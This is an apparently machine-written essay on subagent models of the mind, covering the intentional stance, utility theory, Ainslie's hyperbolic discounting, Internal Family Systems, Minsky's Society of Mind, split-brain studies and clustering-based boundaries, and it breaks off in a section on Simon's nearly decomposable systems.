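# Subagent models of the mind and what counts as one agent

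## What a subagent model is

A subagent model describes a mind as a set of parts, each with its own aims and beliefs, and predicts what the person will do from how the parts interact. People talk like this without any theory, as when someone says that part of them wants to go to the party and part would rather stay in. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and AI researchers have turned this way of talking into models. Once it is a model, it raises the question of what makes a person one agent if their parts also look like agents.

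On Sunday night, a woman sets her alarm for six because she wants to work for an hour before leaving for the office. When it rings on Monday morning, she switches it off and sleeps until seven. That night, she sets it for six again.

One can describe her as a single agent with odd preferences. At bedtime she prefers getting up at six to sleeping until seven, and at six she prefers the reverse. This is odd because it happens week after week and she can see it coming. A single reversal could be explained by something she learned overnight, such as that she had slept badly. She could even pay her brother five pounds at night to promise to drag her out of bed, then five more at six to go away. She would sleep until seven, as she would have without him, but be ten pounds poorer.

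One can also describe her as two subagents, a planner and a sleeper. The planner wants the hour of work and controls the alarm, while the sleeper wants rest and controls the hand that reaches for the button. On this description, neither subagent changes its mind. Control passes from the planner to the sleeper during the night, and the planner makes the deal with the brother to counter the sleeper. But a single agent who foresaw her own change of heart might make the same deal, so the deal alone doesn't show which description is right.

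### Agents and the intentional stance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. That is too strict for parts of a mind, since nobody knows whether the sleeper deliberates. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a looser test based on prediction.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do. In Dennett's example, almost anyone can tell from the outside when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. One needs the physics only in unusual conditions, such as when the clock has been filled with liquid helium. From the intentional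 stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs.

Applied to the woman as a whole, this method wrongly predicts that she will get up, since she wants to do an hour's work and can hear the alarm. It predicts correctly when applied to the planner and the sleeper separately, provided one also knows which of them is in charge at six.

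Dennett sets a very low bar for belief. He says a thermostat turns off the boiler once it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and predicting behavior by attributing beliefs and desires works to some extent even on clams and lightning. The abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system as a believer, "whatever its innards", if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and extensively. A part of a person can pass this test just as a person can, so the test permits talk of subagents, but it also makes such talk very easy to justify. It is therefore sensible to ask whether the extra beliefs and desires yield any predictions that a simpler description would have missed.

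An agent is anything whose behaviour one can usefully predict from the intentional stance. A subagent is a part of a larger agent that is itself an agent in this sense. The whole agent is the larger agent that a set of subagents makes up.

It is harder to assign different beliefs to subagents than different wants, because subagents such as the planner and the sleeper share the same eyes and memory. Dennett's working rule partly explains how their beliefs could differ. Under this rule, we ascribe to a system the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available, so parts with different interests can get different beliefs from the same experience. For example, the sleeper knows how cold the room is, and the planner knows what is due on Thursday. But their beliefs will usually overlap a lot. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who thought that each person has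 many "sub-personalities", wrote in *The Self* (2005) that they generally share most of the person's skills and common-sense knowledge.

### Preferences and utility

"Wants" is too vague for a model that has to predict choices, so most formal work uses preferences, which compare two options at a time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone likes Bangkok better than Amsterdam as a holiday, and Cardiff better than Bangkok. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. For a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for every pair, the agent prefers one option or is indifferent. Transitive means that someone who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, also ranks Cardiff at least as high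 as Amsterdam.

So far the numbers carry only an order: 0, 1 and 2 would do for the three cities, and so would 0, 1 and 100. To measure how much better one city is than another, decision theorists bring in lotteries. Offer the traveller a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and find the probability at which she is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. Say it is 3/4. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must then be worth 3/4, because

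1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the ticket's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent can be described this way exactly when its preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity means that when an option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Independence means that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, at the same odds, never reverses their order. The theorem concerns the pattern of the preferences, whatever produces them, so the agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities.

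The starting point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, and each agent has its own. Two travellers may share all the preferences above, including the 3/4, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. So a modeller cannot simply add the planner's utility to the sleeper's to find what would be best for the woman overall. Someone must first decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and the two sets of preferences don't determine that.

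Some agents have no utility function because their preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. The easiest way to distinguish this from indifference is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a hundred pounds to its salary, but someone who cannot rank them may still be unable to after the raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of comparing the destruction of the pyramids of Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. It is disputed whether incompleteness is a fault. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the comparisons a person makes but does not require her to make all of them.

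### What goes into a model

A subagent model must specify the parts, what each part wants, believes and can control, and the rule by which they settle on an action. People nearly always leave out the rule when they talk about "parts of me", though it can matter as much as the list of parts.

In the alarm example so far, whichever subagent is in charge at a given hour decides. The same two subagents could follow a different rule. Under a veto rule, where nothing changes unless both agree, the woman stays in bed because she is already there and the sleeper won't agree to get up. If some process instead weighs the two against each other, she gets up whenever the planner's reasons are strong enough, such as when she has a train to catch. Minsky's principle of noncompromise is a less obvious rule, which Muco (2015) presents as an answer to conflict in a set of lecture slides, *The Society of Mind*.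 The longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals, until another agent takes control. For example, someone debating whether to get up might end up reading the news on their phone instead.

All of these rules fit a woman who sometimes oversleeps, but they imply different things about what would change her behaviour. Moving the clock across the room helps if she oversleeps because of which subagent controls the button. It helps much less if the two subagents are weighing reasons and the subagent that wants to sleep has the better ones.

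### Descriptive and mechanistic readings

A model like this can be read in two quite different ways. On the descriptive reading, the person behaves as if she consisted of these parts, and the model is good if it predicts what she does. On the mechanistic reading, the parts are separable systems in her brain that do the wanting and believing, and the model is false if nobody could ever find them.

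*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a clear example of the descriptive kind. An agent prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and both toppings to either one, but between pepperoni and mushroom it always keeps whichever it has. No utility function over pizzas produces this behaviour, but a committee of two can, if one member cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushroom, and the committee makes a swap only when neither objects. Wentworth argues that some committee of utility maximisers with a veto rule can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences never run in a circle.

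This shows that a committee would behave like the agent. It does not show that the agent contains one. A person may fail to rank two options because she has not thought about them, or has not had time to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts lack of knowledge or reflection as the most natural source of one main type of incompleteness. More thought would complete her ranking, and no part of her need have objected to anything. Wentworth does go on to the stronger claim, as a hypothesis: if an AI could one day read preferences off a complete map of a human brain's connections, he would bet on its finding several optimisers that negotiate with each other rather than one. That is a bet about brains, and the pizza argument gives it little support. (He has also taken back part of the original case. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, concede that incomplete preferences are not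 harmless after all, because an agent that has them can end up following a strategy that is worse by its own lights than another it could have followed.)

Kaj Sotala takes a mechanistic approach. In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala (2019) calls the single agent a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that usually hides the underlying details but sometimes fails to, so that one has to know them anyway. Sotala sees akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as a disagreement between subagents. In the series of essays that follows, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, Sotala tries to break the brain's functioning down into subsystems that communicate partly through consciousness. Such a claim has to fit the neuroscience as well as the behaviour, so it can fail in ways that the pizza committee cannot. A lot of competition in the brain doesn't involve agents at all.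 When a line drawing of a cube flips between two readings, two patterns of neural activity are presumably competing, but it would make no sense to bargain with either of them.

Mechanistic models also face the old problem of infinite regress. If a person decides because a little person inside her decides, we then have to explain how the little person decides, and so on without end. To avoid this, the parts must be simpler than the whole they are supposed to explain. A planner that only compares schedules is simple enough, but one with moods, regrets and an inner life of its own would need the same kind of explanation as the person.

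### A short history

The earliest well-known argument for dividing the mind is in Plato's *Republic*, cited here in Paul Shorey's translation for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). Socrates argues that one thing cannot, in the same part of itself and at the same time, act in opposite ways about the same object. Yet thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink, so something in them must urge them to drink while something else forbids it. He calls these two parts appetite and reason. He adds a third, spirit, the seat of anger, based on a story about Leontius, who was furious with himself for wanting to stare at the corpses of executed men. The argument requires the opposing desires to occur at the same time. A woman who sets an alarm at night and ignores it at six may simply have changed her mind, so her case supports Plato only if at six she wants both to get up and to stay in bed. The Stoics held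 that the adult human mind has no parts and is rational throughout, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul*. In 1923, Sigmund Freud divided the mind into the id (the drives, and whatever consciousness has repressed), the ego, which deals with external reality, and the super-ego, roughly the conscience. But he also wrote that "The ego is not sharply separated from the id", in a passage that the Library of Congress reproduces in *The Ego and the Id*.

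Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) divided the mind into much smaller parts. In its *Prologue*, Minsky promises to build a mind out of "many little parts, each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents, which can be confusing because Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* compares each one to a simple subroutine in a computer program. Most would be too simple to count as subagents in the sense used here, though the societies they form might qualify. More recently, researchers have taken up the idea in agent foundations, a mostly theoretical field that studies what agents are and how they reason, and that developed around concerns about advanced AI. Wentworth's committees come from this field, as does Ngo's *Coalitional agency*. Ngo thinks that the dynamics inside one kind of agent often recur in other kinds and at other scales. Ngo also finds it hard to describe conflict inside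 a person without granting the subagents some awareness of their situation, but allows that this gets less plausible as the subagents get smaller.

Plato counted three parts, and Minsky's method would yield a very large number. Perhaps there is no single right count. In *The Self*, Minsky compares the mind to a car that will not start. One thinks about mechanical parts if the key is stuck, circuits if there is no spark, and fuel if the tank is empty. He concludes that people should ask which model of themselves suits the purpose at hand. Some divisions must still serve a given purpose better than others, so anyone who uses a subagent model has to say what the parts are, what the evidence for them is, and where one agent stops and the next begins. This last task is already difficult with Freud's blurred border, and some researchers now approach it by clustering, which groups the elements with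 the strongest ties to one another. Users of these models also need to know when they can safely ignore the parts. Economists often treat a company as one actor that maximises profit, even though it may employ ten thousand people who want different things. Sometimes that works well and sometimes it goes badly wrong, and the same must be true of treating the woman with the alarm clock as one person who knows what she wants.

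## Choosing how to divide a mind into parts

The woman with the alarm clock can be divided in several ways. One division is by time, into the person who sets the alarm and the person who hears it. Another is into parts that protect her from something, such as a part that keeps her in bed because her work has been going badly and she dreads facing it. A third is into many small mechanisms that recognise the sound, find the button and remember what day it is. These divisions explain different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

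### Successive selves

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has worked on addiction, divides a person by time. He starts from the fact that people and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, with most of the loss coming early in the wait. The standard formula is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where V is what the reward is worth now, A is its size, D is the delay, and k sets how quickly the value falls as the delay grows. Plotted against delay, V traces a hyperbola, so psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

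Suppose someone with k = 0.2 per day can have 50 pounds now or 100 pounds in ten days. The 50 is worth 50 to her and the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 10), or 33.3, so she takes the 50. If both delays are twenty days longer, the 50 is worth 50/(1 + 0.2 × 20), or 10, and the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or 14.3, so she would rather wait for the 100. When the smaller sum is five days away, both are worth 25 to her. If she plans to wait but can still change her mind, she will drop the plan once the smaller sum is less than five days away.

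She learns nothing in the meantime that would justify the change. Someone who discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by the same fraction for each day of delay, never reverses like this, because adding twenty days to both delays shrinks both values in the same proportion. Ribbonfarm's *The Government Within*, an essay on Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* by someone who studied with Minsky, gives the example of ice cream, which is easy to resist in a shop down the road, harder in the freezer at home, and impossible in a bowl in front of you.

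On Ainslie's view, a person at each moment has to bargain with her later selves. She cannot give them orders, but she can predict what they will do and change their options. Ulysses did this when he had his men tie him to the mast, and the woman does it when she pays her brother to drag her out of bed. She can also make a personal rule, which is more puzzling because she can break it. Ainslie explains that a rule turns each choice into a precedent. One dessert does a dieter little harm, but eating it is evidence that she will eat the next one.

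The formula shows how this could work. Suppose the same woman faces the choice between 50 now and 100 ten days later once every ten days, and assumes that whatever she picks today she will pick every time. Over five choices, the discounted values of the small sums still add up to more than those of the large ones, 89.4 against 87.8. Over six, the large sums are worth more, 95.5 against 93.9. She is as impatient as before, but she now assumes that today's choice settles the next five. Grouping choices this way wouldn't change an exponential discounter's preference, because she would rank every pair in the series the same way as the first.

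The trick works only if she believes it. If she expects to lapse next time whatever she does now, today's choice determines only today's outcome, and she may as well take the 50. Two people with the same k and the same options can therefore behave quite differently. Ainslie acknowledges in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that his account cannot predict a unique preference from a person's incentives, though he writes that it needs no separate faculty of will and no "incompatible goals among brain centers".

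Each of these selves has beliefs and preferences, so each qualifies as an agent under the intentional stance. But there is no natural number of them, since one could divide a life into days or seconds. They also never exist at the same time, which makes them a poor fit for Plato's thirsty man, who wants to drink and refuses to at the same moment. For such cases, Ainslie describes competing "interests", each built around a reward. The Ribbonfarm essay describes the resulting self as a temporary alliance among these interests, though Ainslie grants in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012) that people experience themselves as basically unitary.

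### One value signal or two

Ainslie's arithmetic explains the reversals with only one system for valuing rewards. A rival explanation uses two, an impatient one that responds to rewards available now and a patient one that weighs all rewards alike. Economists have built similar planner-and-doer models. The two-system explanation is a claim about mechanism, so researchers should be able to look for both systems in the brain.

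McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, 14 volunteers chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, and had to wait two to six weeks for the larger amounts. Parts of the limbic system linked to the chemical messenger dopamine were more active when one of the options was available immediately. Two regions associated with abstract thinking, the lateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex, were equally active whatever the delay. When these two regions were relatively more active than the limbic ones, the volunteers tended to choose the later reward.

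That result fits a division into a planner and a sleeper, but it also fits a region that simply tracks how much the options are worth to the person choosing. An immediate reward is usually worth more to her, so such a region would be more active when one of the options was immediate, even if it did not respond to immediacy itself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can work out each person's discount curve from her choices and then check whether activity follows that curve for delayed rewards too.

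Kable and Glimcher (2007) took this approach with ten people in a scanner. They concluded that the brain explicitly represents the subjective value of potential rewards, according to *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*. On their reading, one signal covers rewards at every delay. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification by allowing decision makers to focus on future events* reports that several later studies also found the discounted value of delayed rewards represented in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Those regions were supposed to be part of the impatient system.

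Other results make the two-system reading even harder to defend. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, the nucleus accumbens, a reward area within the striatum, was more active when participants chose the larger, later reward, whereas an impatient system should be less active then. The paper suggests that participants waited only when they valued the later reward highly, and that the activity reflected this value. A meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, found that impulsive choices and subjective value activate largely the same areas. It found no area consistently more active when people chose to wait, though a patient system should produce such activity.

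The details are far from settled, and *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a review of the earlier work, reports no agreement on what each region contributes. But the evidence now favours a shared value signal that other regions feed into. The right temporoparietal junction, for instance, seems to help people wait by keeping their attention on what will happen to them later. The region would then be supplying information, which doesn't require it to want anything. The planner and the sleeper therefore don't seem to be separate organs, though they might still be useful names for what one valuation system does at bedtime and at six in the morning.

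### Parts that protect

Internal Family Systems (IFS), a school of psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz, divides the mind according to the job each part does in keeping pain away. An "exile" holds the memory of something the person could not cope with at the time, such as a humiliating romantic rejection. A "manager" tries to prevent anything from stirring up that memory, perhaps by making sure she never asks anyone out. A "firefighter" takes over when the memory surfaces anyway, and might get her drunk. Schwartz takes these parts quite literally. In an interview (Kseib, 2021, *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*), he calls them natural sub-personalities that people are born with, and says that trauma forces them into harmful roles.

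Kaj Sotala at first thought the Internal Family Systems model was nonsense. His *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* uses a story about a robot to try to show how something very like the model could arise from ordinary learning.

The robot learns by trial and error, so it may wreck itself before it has learned what to avoid. It may also narrowly escape disaster, forget about it and repeat the mistake. So its designers give it a permanent store of danger states, meaning situations that came shortly before a disaster. The designers cannot list every possible disaster in advance, so they install damage sensors. When these register serious harm, the robot saves the situation and the moments leading up to it. It uses this store to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end badly, so a robot that has burned its finger on one stove becomes wary of other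 stoves too.

But the fear model raises the alarm only when danger is already close. The designers therefore add a manager, a program that learns which actions tend to set off the alarm and blocks them beforehand. They also add a firefighter, a program that gets the robot away as fast as possible once the alarm has sounded. The exile is the stored memory of the original event, which sets off the alarm when something resembles that event. IFS holds that exiles split off to protect the rest of the mind from damage. Sotala instead thinks the memory stays separate because the robot must not lose it.

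These programs need a way to affect one another, and Sotala borrows one from global workspace theory, an influential theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many brain systems work in parallel outside awareness and share a workspace that can hold very little at a time. Whatever enters the workspace becomes conscious and available to all the systems. For example, someone absorbed in a book is not aware of the traffic outside, although her auditory system is monitoring it. When there is a crash, that system pushes the sound into the workspace, and the sentence she was reading drops out.

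In the robot, each program submits items to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. Programs that submit the same item are in effect voting for it. At each step the system picks one item at random, with chances in proportion to the votes. An intention leads to action only if it is picked several steps in a row, which gives a minority a lot of power. If it needs three steps, an intention with 80 per cent of the votes gets through a given run of three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If a manager's votes cut its share to 50 per cent, it gets through one time in eight.

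The manager can do this by voting for anything else, so its work might look to the robot like forgetfulness or an odd lack of interest. Sotala also gives the robot a program that narrates its actions as those of a single self. This program receives only what reaches the workspace, so it would describe the robot as absent-minded and omit the manager.

This design explains why people persist in behaviour that does them no good. Managers and firefighters act on the alarm, and they can silence it without removing the danger, as when someone puts an unopened bill in a drawer. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala describes a man, Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to refuse anyone anything. One protective part still stops him from saying no as an adult, so he agrees to far too much. A second keeps him away from people who might ask. When that isn't enough, a third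 makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Each part solves a problem that the previous one caused. A model with a single planner would have trouble explaining why Eric doesn't just say no.

According to IFS, everyone also has a calm and curious "Self" underneath the parts. Sotala, who found this claim the hardest to accept, came to see the Self as the state a mind is in when no part has an outsized share of the votes. On this reading, the Self is a condition of the whole system, so there is no need to count it as another part.

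Sotala has since become more cautious about the parts as well. *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022) describes them as something like "clusters of beliefs and emotions and values" that become active at different times. In one IFS case study, a "confuser" part distracts a client from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala thinks it more likely that the client once became confused while upset, the confusion happened to push the bad feeling out of the workspace, and his brain learned to repeat what had brought relief. Sotala doesn't believe that anything in the client's brain is setting out to confuse him.

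### What the therapy trials show

People who practise IFS often say that it works, and treat this as a reason to believe in the parts. When Sotala wrote his robot story, he found conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence beyond a few pilot studies. But the Australian Psychological Society's *Internal family systems therapy* cites an early study in which 92 per cent of participants no longer met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder a month after treatment.

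Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, assigned 60 patients with PTSD to either group internal family systems therapy (IFS) or a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Both treatments had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. The IFS patients attended more sessions and liked them better. Clinician-rated symptoms fell substantially in both groups, with no significant difference between them. With 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest advantage for either treatment, but it gives no sign that talking to one's parts achieves anything that a well-run programme without it cannot.

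*Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 30 patients who enrolled in the same IFS programme, 24 of whom completed the study. Their symptoms fell by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and those who became more self-compassionate tended to improve more. The study had no control group, and Ally and colleagues say they cannot attribute the change to the therapy.

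Even if a larger trial found that IFS works better than everything else, that would not show that the parts exist, because the therapy involves many things besides parts. Patients recall painful memories in safety, see them from a distance and practise kindness towards themselves, and any of these might help a person whose mind had no parts. Sotala himself offers an explanation that doesn't require the parts to be real. If someone pictures her fear as a lonely six-year-old, she can use the abilities she has for comforting real children, and he thinks this works better when she treats the imagined child as real, even though it isn't.

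Patients' reports of their parts are weak evidence too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* stresses that clients are supposed to discover their parts, not make them up. A client might look inward for what is sabotaging her relationships and meet a snake called Sabby, which says it has been guarding against heartbreak. But the therapist has told the client to look for a part, and some novelists also report that their characters talk back to them. Sotala says the method works very well for him, although his own parts don't talk and he experiences them more as bodily sensations and scraps of desire.

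### Small agents with small jobs

Minsky divided the mind by function, and much more finely. One of his main examples in *The Society of Mind* is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder relies on one agent to choose a place for the tower, another to add blocks and a third to decide when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, get hold of it and put it on top. Builder itself only switches other agents on and off, but together with all the agents beneath it, it can build towers. Minsky calls this larger unit an agency.

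The agencies are the best candidates for subagents here, and Minsky describes them as rivals. In a passage Sotala quotes in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Minsky is trying to work on a problem but is getting bored and sleepy. He imagines that a competitor, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it first, and his anger keeps him working for a while. Minsky says his agency for Work used Anger to stop Sleep.

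Minsky asks why Work could not simply switch Sleep off. He answers that we would then wear out our bodies, just as a species able to turn off hunger or pain would soon die out. He infers that evolution must have removed the direct connections, leaving agencies to influence one another indirectly, through means such as fantasy. One anecdote and a plausible story about evolution are weak evidence, but the idea addresses why self-control takes so much trickery, which the other divisions mostly pass over. It also fits Ainslie's arithmetic quite well, since the fantasy replaces the distant reward of solving the problem with the immediate one of annoying Challenger.

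Morgan (2013), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, implemented the bottom four layers of the architecture from Minsky's later book *The Emotion Machine*. Two layers react to events, one plans, and one reflects on the planning. Together they stack blocks and learn from failed attempts. The program shows that a system made of such parts can run, but not whether human brains have the same layers.

### Cutting the brain in half

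Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. This is perhaps the most literal way to divide a mind. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In the classic experiments, patients shown a picture on their left said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the right object with their left hand. One patient, known as Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but did not know why.

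*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the dispute, describes another experiment with Joe. The experimenters flashed a digit to his right hemisphere. Joe guessed aloud until he got it right, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. This looks like two agents playing a guessing game, though the review points out that a single agent who knew the digit but had trouble finding the word for it might do the same.

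*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the textbook account with extensive tests of two patients. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they were fully aware of whether something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, and they could identify it, locate it and judge its orientation well above chance. The results were the same whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Another review, *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), calls this a single conscious agent with split perception.

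Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied with less dramatic explanations. Deeper connections that the surgeons leave intact may carry rough information about where something is. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side. A patient called JW, shown "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, used his left hand to draw a fire and then a dog on top of it. The hand had responded to both words, but he never drew a sausage in a bun, so nothing had put the two words together.

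The hemispheres can also give each other cues, which Volz and colleagues call cross-cueing. A patient called LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that the experimenters had flashed to his silent right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger digits. He admitted counting under his breath until one of the numbers "stood out". Slow answers of this kind are a sign of cross-cueing, but Pinto and colleagues did not report reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, which leaves a gap in their case.

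Volz and colleagues think there are two streams of consciousness after the operation. In one experiment they cite, patients found a target about twice as fast when the search display was spread over both sides of the visual field as when it was all on one side. People with intact brains showed no such gain. Evidently, each hemisphere searched on its own. However, healthy brains run many unconscious processes in parallel, so independent searching need not mean separate awareness.

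More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient, DDC, was very poor at matching two items across the midline, though he felt sure he was doing well. When the task forced him to go slowly, one step at a time, he could combine what the two hemispheres had seen. The paper attributes this to a conscious process that survives the operation, but we would also expect slow, deliberate success if his hemispheres were cueing each other.

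De Haan and colleagues judge that the evidence cannot yet show whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They suggest asking both hemispheres to make a free choice at the same time by imagining one of several things, and using a scanner to identify each hemisphere's choice. Two agents would be unlikely to keep making the same choice. Global workspace theory seems to imply that a split brain contains two consciousnesses, because each hemisphere has its own frontal hub for broadcasting information, so finding only one would challenge the theory.

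Under the intentional stance, one can ask about agents without first settling how many streams of consciousness there are. Saying that the right hemisphere knows the digit and the left doesn't helps predict the guessing game, but giving them different wants doesn't, since both are trying to get the answer right. Outside the laboratory, patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged, apart from some incidents soon after surgery, such as a hand that moves against the speaking patient's will. So if a split brain contains two agents, they mostly differ in what they know, whereas the planner and the sleeper have much the same information but different aims.

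### Little people and mere components

Ribbonfarm, though sympathetic to Minsky, concedes that theories like these are easy to accuse of an infinite regress. The way to avoid the regress is to make the parts simpler than the whole, and some of these divisions do this much better than others.

Minsky's model is the best at explaining the mind with parts simpler than the whole, because an agent that only finds blocks needs no mind. Sotala's robot does nearly as well, since a manager is just a program that predicts alarms and votes accordingly. Ainslie's selves are as complicated as the person, because each of them is the person at a certain moment. But he uses them only to explain why choices made at different times conflict, and leaves the discounting formula to explain how anyone makes a choice at all. IFS does worst, at least when people take it literally. The Australian Psychological Society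 describes parts as "independent, living, breathing entities inside us". A part like that could presumably have painful memories of its own, and would then need its own managers to suppress them.

A second objection, which applies even if one escapes the regress, is that the brain may have many components but hardly any that are agents. Some brain regions process sound and others coordinate movement, and saying that they have beliefs and desires adds nothing. A critic can say the same about firefighters. If drinking dulls a person's pain, ordinary learning will make her drink again, so the explanation doesn't need a part that wants to protect her.

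The critic is right about many habits. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala treats the habit of checking one's phone when bored as a subagent, while admitting that this is a drastic simplification. The word seems to add little here, since the habit has a trigger and a response but no apparent aim. Eric's case supports the term better. If his friends stopped accepting exhaustion as an excuse, a simple habit would stop working and gradually fade, whereas a part trying to keep him from having to refuse people would find him another excuse. When behaviour changes but still serves the same end, ascribing an aim helps us predict the new behaviour, which a list of triggers and responses would miss.

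So the objection rules out many supposed subagents, but not all. It also assumes that an agent inside the brain would have to be one of the brain's components, like the auditory cortex. Eric's protective part, if he has one, would draw on childhood memories, a fear of other people's anger and a set of ready excuses, and these probably involve many regions that also do other work. A brain scan organised by region could easily miss it. To find it, one would have to start from the memories, fears and excuses and see which go together.

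## Drawing boundaries by clustering

A psychologist who used clustering to look for Eric's protective part would first choose what to sort, such as his memories, fears and excuses. She would then need a measure of how closely any two of these belong together, and a method for grouping them based on those measurements. Most methods have a setting, called the resolution, that determines how strong the ties between items must be for them to count as one cluster. Finally, she should check that the groups stay much the same when she leaves out some of the data or collects more the following month. If the protective part disappears when she drops a single questionnaire answer, it is probably an accident of her data.

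The choice of measure can completely change the clusters. A psychologist who groups motives by agreement will separate the planner and the sleeper, because they disagree about what to do at six. If she groups motives by how strongly they affect one another, the two may end up in the same cluster, because each is always reacting to the other.

### Agreement of beliefs and goals

Ngo defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals, within a larger agent, that are roughly consistent with each other. Consistency is a matter of degree, so a subagent might consist of someone's beliefs and desires about a single object under a strict standard, but could include a whole ideology under a looser one.

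Ngo gives no formula for consistency. One simple option is to count how often two goals favour the same action. Suppose the woman with the alarm clock keeps a diary of twenty choices. Her wish for promotion and her wish to please her boss favour the same action in eighteen of them, but her wish for promotion and her wish for sleep agree in only six. The first two wishes would be grouped together under almost any threshold, and the wish for sleep would join them only if the threshold were very low. The count also depends on her beliefs, because they affect which action each goal favours. If she stopped believing that her boss notices who arrives early, the first two wishes might agree less often.

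Comparing goals two at a time can mislead, though. Any two of a late night out, eight hours' sleep and an hour's work before the office are compatible, but the woman can't have all three. Bennett (2024) gives a stricter test in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* Each part of a system has a set of policies, or ways of responding to situations, that are acceptable to it. The parts form one collective if at least one policy appears in every set. Her three plans fail this test, although a method that compares pairs would group them together. Bennett adds that outside constraints can break up a collective. If they rule out every policy the parts had in common, only some smaller group of parts can still act together. He likens this to cancer, in which cells stop acting as part of the body, though he says the comparison is only an analogy.

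Agreement has a second weakness: it cannot be used to distinguish copies. Two fans of the same football club may want and believe exactly the same things about Saturday's match, but they are still two agents. Similarly, one person might have two fears of speaking in public, one from a bad day at school and one from a bad day at work, with the same content and the same effect on what she does. Therapy could cure one and leave the other.

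### Strength of interaction

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon described a way of dividing systems that doesn't require their parts to want anything. He imagined a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Good but imperfect walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

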